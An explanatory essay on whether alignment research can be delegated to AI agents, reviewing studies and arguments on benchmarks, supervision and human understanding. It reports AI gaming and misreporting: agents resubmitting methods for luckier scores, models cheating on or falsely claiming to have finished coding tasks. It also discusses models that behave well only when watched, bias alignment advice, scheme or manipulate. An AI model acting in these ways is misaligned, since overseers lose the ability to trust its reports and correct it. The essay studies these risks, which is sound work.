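For example, if training raised a model's honesty rate from 40% to 70%, the method closed half the gap to perfect honesty. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the scores using a geometric mean. The combined score was zero if a method failed to improve even one benchmark, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on a single test. The evaluator also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

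The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also improved results on a benchmark hidden from them, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every comparison, the models behaved better under Petri, a tool designed to provoke bad behaviour in multi-turn conversations. The Petri results are a cleaner test of these methods because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose which ones to carry forward.

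Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and together they contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This comparison favours the agents, because the people had to submit an idea without trying it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which shows how hard it is to get a training method right without seeing results. The agents could learn from failed attempts, and their score was the best of roughly 150, so it probably benefited from some luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They also started 30 new runs from human ideas and let another 30 choose their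 own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. That is better evidence that the agents didn't need an experienced researcher to tell them where to start.

Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method clearly enough for a person to understand and check. This was a sensible precaution, but the scores and the drop in the models' sycophancy would have been the same if nobody had read any of the 1,601 papers.

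A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result. An agent doing conceptual work could similarly reword a definition until a reader liked it, but it would be hard to write a rule that distinguishes this from honest revision.

For conceptual research, the main limitation of the study is that people had already decided what to measure. The study describes deception as stating something the model "privately knows to be false" when under pressure. A conceptual researcher could spend years working out what it means for a model to know something privately. The agents didn't have to, because the benchmarks already contained a working answer. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks existed, and they warn that the results may not apply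 to open-ended research. They add that agents have nothing to aim for when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

### Judgement inside the experiments

Even after a successful experiment on deception, someone has to decide whether the model is now safe. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that decisions like this make empirical alignment research harder to delegate than it looks.

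They imagine a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish that the next one is safe. It ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). They assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, and ask what could still go wrong. Such agents might still cheat on a task or exaggerate their results.

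They are concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, but people can still judge the results of some fuzzy tasks well. For example, it's hard to write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses very reliably. A fuzzy task becomes hard to supervise when people's judgement of the results is systematically wrong.

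Deciding what a measurement shows is one such task. A company can't safely test whether an advanced AI would cause a disaster by giving it the chance, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as how honestly the AI answers test questions or how weaker models behave. They then have to judge how much these reveal about the danger. The benchmarks and Petri conversations that Chen and colleagues used are such substitutes.

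Combining evidence is another difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest a new system isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper would have a 30% chance of looking reassuring even if the system were scheming. If the papers could only go wrong independently, the chance of all ten doing so would be $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million. Now suppose that 10 of those 30 percentage points come from the possibility that the shared theory is false, in which case all ten papers go wrong together. The chance that all ten are wrong is now at least 10%, but checking the papers one at a time couldn't reveal this, because each is exactly as reliable as before.

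Scientists make serious errors of judgement even without AI. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 eventually led them to abandon the idea. Physics recovered from this mistake because physicists could keep testing the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not have this opportunity, since a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

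This makes it difficult to give the experiments to AI systems and keep the conceptual work for people. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose what to look for, interpret ambiguous conversations and decide how to present the results, and each choice affects the assessment. Carlsmith also thinks safety assessment is partly conceptual, but he is cautiously optimistic that people could build a trustworthy automated alignment researcher without relying on a major conceptual advance they couldn't test. If he's right, people might be able to do most of the conceptual work needed at that stage themselves.

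Bowkis and colleagues' argument also gives a reason to doubt his plan for extending trust from easy tasks to difficult ones. Suppose a company wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. It could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that this skill carries over. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent may become very good at predicting something else. The company also couldn't measure whether the skill had carried over unless it could already recognise a good honesty experiment. Breaking the task into parts would help only if people could judge the parts more reliably than the whole, and somebody would still have to recombine them correctly.

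This doesn't show that Carlsmith's plan would fail, and some of the experiments Bowkis and colleagues recommend are very similar to his. For example, they suggest using recently completed research that a model hasn't seen, because researchers already know how it turned out. Both proposals depend on finding practice problems that are similar enough to the real ones, and judging whether they are is itself a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

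### Why an AI's errors may be harder to find

Human researchers also misjudge evidence and share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors will be harder to find in AI-generated research.

Training an AI on people's approval, as in RLHF, rewards the errors that those people miss. Human researchers also want to impress their reviewers, but nobody has trained them so intensively to do it. The problem is less serious when the reward comes from a measurement, as it did for the agents working on sycophancy, but in conceptual research approval is almost the only reward available.

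An AI may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might write a test for scheming and save it under a file name that includes the word "scheming", where the model being tested could see it. A reviewer who noticed this could fix it in seconds. Reviewers will probably get better at spotting such mistakes with experience, at least until they switch to a new model that makes different ones.

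AI agents that share the same training are also likely to make similar mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods that agents proposed for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Some of this similarity was deliberate, because the agents could read one another's results, and they were converging on methods that worked rather than on errors. But five such agents still don't provide five independent opinions. Human researchers have the same problem to a lesser degree, since they read the same papers and follow the same fashions.

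Research also becomes harder to review as the amount of it grows. A safety assessment based on thousands of AI-written papers would involve many more possible connections between papers than one based on fifty, and reviewers would have less time for each paper.

Finally, the solution to a difficult alignment problem may depend on arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because they lack the concepts. Malfatti's devout Newton was in this position when the angel told him about curved space-time. This reason is the most speculative of the five, since it concerns systems much more advanced than their human reviewers, but it's also the most closely connected with deconfusion. However carefully people check an argument, they can't find an error in it if they don't understand it. A better explanation might help if it gave them the missing concepts and not just the feeling of having them.

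Bowkis and colleagues haven't compared the number of undetected errors in human and AI-written research, which would be very hard to do, but they cite developers' reports of misbehaviour by current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that such errors are common, but they include only the errors that people caught. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors are still fairly easy to catch, so their main claim is a prediction about harder tasks.

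### Convincing but wrong

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks disaster is most likely to come from plausible but faulty research rather than from AI systems that scheme. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (Demski, 2025) quotes his argument. "Slop" is a rude word for the low-quality material AI can produce in huge quantities. In Wentworth's scenario, a company asks an early but very useful AI to work out how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces something that looks fine at first glance. Nobody can test it on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, so the company believes it has solved the problem and carries on.

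As models improved, Demski found the mistakes in their mathematical proofs harder to spot. When he described a technical problem to a model and asked for a proof, he would get one that looked plausible but assumed the conclusion in one of its steps. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and he took even longer to find the holes in proofs by OpenAI's o1.

Those models are now old, and AI systems have since produced important proofs that mathematicians have checked. This weakens his evidence about mathematics, but people can check proofs. He suggests that he could always ask a model for a version of its proof that a computer can verify, and count it as a failure if the model can't provide one. A researcher who doubts an AI's definition of agency can't test it this way.

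One commenter objected that an AI that produces slop should also have bad ideas about how to improve itself, so it shouldn't lead to a superintelligence. Demski answered that a company can quickly test most ideas for improving an AI and discard the ones that don't work. The dangerous ideas seem to work at first and cause problems much later. He therefore prefers to distinguish between short-term and long-term effects, rather than between making AI more capable and making it safe. On this view, the manager's sycophancy project is easy to delegate because she can see the effect within an hour, but it would be harder to delegate if she wanted to know how the model would behave after a year of further training.

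The same commenter doubted that slop was the real problem. If an AI can't solve alignment, the commenter argued, it hardly matters whether it gives a convincing wrong answer or says "I don't know", because people will build a superintelligence anyway. Some people already believe they have solved the problem, without an AI persuading them. Demski accepted that his view depends to some extent on "I don't know" being a much better answer. Nguyen's account of clarity supports him, since people who still feel confused have a reason to keep inquiring, but that would help only if the company were willing to wait.

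A more optimistic reply to Wentworth is that AI systems already help with conceptual questions. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that the best models seemed decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and that he had found them helpful to think with. He considers it an open question whether conceptual research will be harder to automate in practice. It might be easier in one respect, because it doesn't require waiting for experiments to finish.

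A philosopher's opinion of a model's philosophy is some evidence of its quality, although people using ChatGPT for logical reasoning problems overestimated how well they had done. But this philosopher was describing work for which he remained responsible. If a model suggests an objection to one of his arguments, he has to understand the objection well enough to answer it or change the argument. He could approve of a finished essay from the model without having to answer an objection or change an argument.

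## Do humans need to understand the result themselves?

The manager who asked an AI agent which networks count as optimisers couldn't say what a correct answer would look like. Wentworth thinks this kind of ignorance is the main obstacle to getting alignment research from AI systems, and that making the AI a better expert does little to remove it.

### The ignorant client

Wentworth opens *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) with a satirical video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw them, but the client takes this to mean that drawing them is possible in principle.

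Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to an AI to be in the client's position. The expert might deliver something that looks right and hide its problems. The client and the expert might each wrongly believe that they have understood the other. Or a well-meaning expert might ignore the incoherent parts of the request and guess wrong about what the client needs.

Wentworth's example is a person who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has just proposed. Colleagues look inside the network and find that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question, not working out how to deceive anyone. Their boss is relieved and decides to trust the answer. But if the model is only predicting typical text, its answer is no evidence of whether the plan is good, a problem everyone missed because they were checking only for deception.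 The example suits the models of 2023 better than today's, and Wentworth expected many people to spot this mistake. He thought the real ones would be subtler.

It takes some expertise to recognise an expert, so hiring a better one doesn't solve the problem. Wentworth quotes the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who says that people without taste can't hire a good designer, since they can't judge a portfolio and awards tend to follow fashion. Similarly, when training an AI, people who can't tell expert writing on alignment from a good imitation will reward both. They also won't know that anything has gone wrong, so they can't improve the AI by trial and error.

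### Trusting people who know more than you

Yet people delegate to experts all the time. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique but is usually right to have the operation. People can also check many things they couldn't have done themselves. Similarly, a reviewer of Wentworth's essay argues that it's easier to comprehend an idea than to invent it. If that were mostly false, the reviewer adds, someone who had solved alignment would be no better at convincing others than someone with a wrong solution.

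The patient relies on people who understand surgery, such as the doctors who trained and licensed the surgeon, and on hospitals that can count how many patients recover. If an AI proposes a new concept of agency, there may be no experts who understand it and no outcomes to count. The point about checking is stronger, because a schoolchild can check Cantor's pairing even though hardly anyone could have invented it. Checking a single counterexample, such as Filan's liver, is just as easy, but checking that a definition has no counterexamples is much harder.

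The reviewer also sees two problems with relying on an AI trained to explain its answers as usefully as possible. People who don't understand alignment can't tell whether training on other subjects has made the AI good at explaining alignment. And a reckless company might ask its AI for a plan, get a reckless one, and follow it. The reviewer still thinks a company could benefit somewhat if it moved one step at a time, reflected at length on the AI's proposals, and had strong protections against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

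In his essay, Wentworth already gives much of his answer to the point about checking. A client who understands a little more usually does a little better, even if their understanding is still incomplete. If the boss had thought about failures other than deception, he would have been more likely to notice this one. So people can check more than they can do, but they can check more as they understand more. Wentworth therefore advises anyone who hopes to hand alignment over to AI to learn more about alignment first, especially the difficult parts. He and the reviewer disagree mainly about how far people could get with the understanding they have now.

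A better interface might make up for some of what the client lacks. Wentworth recalls a story about an aeroplane whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and sat side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, until someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. But the designer of such a fix has to know which mistakes people will make. GPT Tutor needed teachers to list pupils' common mistakes for much the same reason.

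### Proving the result

A conceptual result might be useful even if no human understands it. If an AI can turn the result into mathematics and prove it, a program such as Lean can check every step of the proof.

Somebody still has to understand what the theorem means. Suppose an AI gives Wentworth's client a computer-checked proof that seven lines can all be perpendicular to one another. This is true in seven-dimensional space, but on a flat page the limit is two. The client doesn't have to follow the proof to see that it won't help him, but he does have to know that the theorem is about a different kind of space.

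Mathematicians had agreed for decades on what Erdős was asking in the unit-distance problem, so stating it was the easy part. With a concept like "optimiser", most of the research is deciding what statement to prove. An AI could use the definition Filan criticised, along with some uncontroversial assumptions about livers and salaries, to prove that Filan's liver optimises his bank balance, and Lean would accept the proof.

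So people who use this route still have to understand the formal definition well enough to judge whether it captures what they care about. But they can skip the reasoning that leads from the definition to its consequences, which could save a lot of work if the definition is short and the reasoning is long.

### Letting other AI systems use it

An AI could also give its new concept directly to other AI systems. One system might use it to sort networks into optimisers and non-optimisers, and another might run extra tests on the optimisers. The manager would see only a list of the networks that passed.

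People already benefit from ideas they don't understand. Hardly anyone who makes a phone call could write down Maxwell's equations, but they can all tell whether the call connected, which is all they need to judge. The manager can't tell so quickly whether her list is what she wanted, so someone with a usable understanding of the concept would have to judge beforehand whether the sorting picks out the networks she is worried about.

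AI systems would also have to apply the concept to cases that nobody had foreseen. In a follow-up to his essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith argues that this makes philosophy important to alignment. Philosophers propose an account of a concept, test it on unusual cases, and revise either the account or their judgement of the cases until the two fit. For example, if knowledge is justified true belief, someone who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped twelve hours ago knows what time it is. Most philosophers think she doesn't, so they look for a better account. Carlsmith compares familiar cases to an AI's training data and unusual ones to situations unlike any in that data.

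He wants AI systems to do "human-like" philosophy, not just correct philosophy, because some questions may not have a single correct answer. For example, people who ask whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable may have to extend their moral ideas to a case those ideas don't settle. There may be several reasonable ways to extend them, and people can care which one an AI uses even if none is objectively right. Teaching an AI to do it their way might be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it physics.

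Carlsmith thinks a very advanced AI will probably be able to work out how people would extend a concept, so he worries more about whether it will be disposed to extend it that way. His main example is manipulation. A superintelligence could influence people in ways they can't understand, and he thinks it will have to apply the concept to those cases as people would want.

This example raises a problem for both sides of the argument. If the cases are beyond human understanding, nobody can insist that people understand every result. But what makes the AI's answer right is that people would endorse it, so the obvious test is to have people think through some of the cases they can follow and compare their conclusions with the AI's. They would need usable understanding of those cases, and they couldn't safely rely on the AI to explain them, because the test is meant to check whether it manipulates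 people.

Carlsmith doesn't think an AI has to get all of philosophy right. Some disagreements, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, do little harm. The worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, are wrong on any ordinary view, and an AI that is unsure about a harder case can often ask. He suggests first building systems that avoid obviously dangerous behaviour, then using them to help with subtler problems. Questions about manipulation may need answers before then, because those systems could already be able to manipulate people.

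"Optimiser" is probably an easier concept to hand over. Carlsmith suggests that some conceptual questions, such as whether a new technology is safe, have objective answers that even an alien species would tend to agree on. A definition meant to find dangerous networks either finds them or doesn't, whatever people think of it. People can also test similar judgements on older or less risky systems, which they can't do in ethics, where waiting never reveals the answer.

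### Trusting the process

When the manager tests a definition on the liver, she is judging the AI's output, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation. Asking how developers trained the AI and how well it has done on other questions would be process-focused evaluation. Most real judgements combine the two. When researchers judge a colleague's paper, for instance, they read it, but they usually also have good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to do good research and not just to please them. Such evidence may be harder to get about an AI, so people may have to examine its work more carefully than they would a colleague's. But the harder the work is to judge, the more they have to rely on evidence about the process.

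One way to get a trustworthy process might be to train an AI to imitate a particular expert, whom Carlsmith calls Bob. If the imitation were good enough, people could trust it wherever they would trust Bob. Carlsmith is unsure whether this would work, because Bob may not have written enough to train on and his thoughts aren't available as training data. Even if it did, someone would first have to know that Bob was good at conceptual research.

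People must still judge whether an AI that does well on questions they can check will also do well on those they can't. For this they need a usable understanding of how AI systems learn and how to test them, but they don't need to understand the new concept of agency. That is an advantage, because researchers can run experiments on AI systems. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, researchers would still have to decide whether the practice questions were similar enough to the real ones.

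Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, doubts that such experiments will stay informative. In his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), he argues that models increasingly understand their circumstances and will behave well whenever they think someone may be watching. Models may already be as capable as they can get before people can no longer trust evidence of their good behaviour. He also fears that models may be close to systematically biasing their advice on alignment, perhaps because they have preferences about how developers will train future models.

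If Selsam is right, evidence about the process will run out when people need it most. He supports his view partly with recent incidents in which groups of AI agents behaved in ways nobody had predicted, including sacrificing themselves for the group. These incidents are evidence that training can produce aims its designers didn't intend, but not that tests have stopped working, which is more of a forecast. Carlsmith agrees that a scheming AI could corrupt the evidence, so he treats detecting and preventing scheming as an especially important part of judging the process.

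### Hand-off

People could rely on any of these routes and still supervise the research. Carlsmith reserves "hand-off" for the point when humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the safety or quality of automated alignment research. He distinguishes this from building an AI that can safely do such research as well as the best human experts. Such an AI might still need supervision, even if it were much better than any person. Supervision needn't slow the AI down much, because it could keep working while people evaluated its results and intervened only if they found a problem, but this works only if they can recognise problems.

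There is a serious argument that requiring people to understand every result before anyone builds on it could make AI less safe. Human researchers are scarce and slow compared with AI systems. If AI speeds up the work of making AI more capable while safety research has to wait for people, Carlsmith expects safety to fall dangerously far behind unless developers hold back.

He also discusses ways of making human thinkers more capable, such as whole brain emulation, running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. This might produce researchers who are better at alignment than people are now and have human values from the start. But he worries that it would take longer than developers are willing to wait.

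### Losing track without deciding to

Several people at AI companies describe hand-off as a gradual change rather than a decision by a company. Selsam writes in his statement that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research driven by models. Bodkin and colleagues quote more of the passage, where he says that researchers and engineers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world" and that he barely looks at raw code.

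They also quote an OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon. He says that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra, the company's latest flagship model, to read what another has produced. He adds that people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

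Company reports suggest that such working habits are common, though they don't measure understanding. Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. By its definition, Claude leads when it does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that someone could do all three without understanding the work. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, says the company is moving towards a further stage in which Claude starts most agents itself and people step in only when something looks unusual.

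These statements come from only a few people, and some of them were arguing for a conclusion, as Selsam was when he tried to persuade readers that the risks are severe. Most of the statements are also about code, and someone who doesn't read the code may still understand the research. Programmers stopped reading most machine code long ago and still know what their programs do, but that is because the software that produces machine code follows fixed rules, which language models don't. The Anthropic employee's remark matters most because it is about someone who needed to understand the work and couldn't.

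"Ownership" can also mean responsibility rather than understanding. The online publication Every reports that anyone at OpenAI can now use AI to build applications that depend on the company's shared data systems. When one fails, Tang's infrastructure team inherits it. "Nobody owns it anymore except us," Tang says. Such a team can be responsible for an application it had no part in designing.

Using one AI to check another doesn't necessarily help people understand either of them. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Maja Trębacz describes an OpenAI system in which a model reviews every internal code change. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive, but she warns that developers may rely on it too much, and the reviewer is part of the same model that writes the code. A positive reaction shows that a comment seemed useful, but the developer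 may still have been unable to find the fault alone. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that keeping a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person can see into it independently. A person who knows the work only through a second copy of the model that did it doesn't have that independent view.

### How little understanding is too little?

People who supervise AI clearly have to understand something, but not everything. In *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, which they define as the least understanding a person in a given role needs to keep oversight meaningful. Below it, oversight becomes "empty". The person still approves results and can press the stop button, but no longer knows enough to tell when to press it or what to do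 next.

People can meet the threshold without being able to do the work themselves. A software developer can forget the exact grammar of a programming language, but she needs to know what must always be true of the program and how it could fail. More generally, Lin and colleagues want supervisors to be able to verify results, reconstruct the reasoning behind them, and recognise when a system is operating outside its limits. These abilities overlap a good deal with usable understanding.

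Lin and colleagues expect that nobody will notice what the supervisor has forgotten as long as the AI performs well, so the more reliable the AI is, the longer the loss stays hidden. It shows when something unusual happens and she has to work out which assumption failed, which is why they think oversight tends to collapse suddenly rather than decline gradually. Their concern is different from inattention, because a supervisor who is watching closely might notice at once that something is wrong but have no idea how to fix it.

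Nobody seems to have measured such a threshold for alignment research. Lin and colleagues introduce theirs with a schematic graph in which human understanding falls as people delegate more to AI and eventually crosses the threshold, but the graph isn't based on data about actual supervisors. Bodkin and colleagues say that the framework doesn't specify how to apply it to leading AI companies, and they propose comprehension audits partly to fill that gap. But people choose the pass mark in an audit, and while their choice might be sensible, nobody has shown that oversight starts to fail just below it. Bodkin and colleagues also say that their suggested measures of inattention, such as the number of comments reviewers write, don't give a clear threshold.

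There may be no single threshold for adequate understanding. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues that how much is adequate depends on who needs it, what it's about and what it's for. A manager who only has to decide which networks deserve further study could work with a rougher idea of "optimiser" than the person who has to certify that a network isn't one.

Wentworth's view that a little more understanding usually helps a little also seems to conflict with the idea of a sudden collapse. The two may be more compatible than they look. Suppose that noticing a mistake requires $k$ different ideas, and that a supervisor has each of them with probability $p$, independently of the others. Her chance of having everything she needs is

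$$p^k.$$

If the mistake takes only one idea to notice, a fall in $p$ from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers her chance from 90% to 80%. If it takes ten, the same fall lowers her chance from about 35% to 11%. So as her understanding gradually declined, she could still catch nearly as many simple mistakes but miss most of the complicated ones she used to catch, with no exact point at which her oversight became empty. The ideas someone needs are unlikely to be independent in practice, but the example shows why catching plenty of simple mistakes is weak evidence that a supervisor can still catch complicated ones.

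Researchers could test this by planting mistakes of varying difficulty in AI-written analyses, then comparing the number each supervisor finds to her score on an unaided test. If the number dropped sharply below a certain score, that would support Lin and colleagues, while a steady rise with score would support Wentworth. The planted mistakes would have to be ones that experts agree on, so the experiment would be least informative about the disputed concepts for which people most need to know how much understanding is enough.
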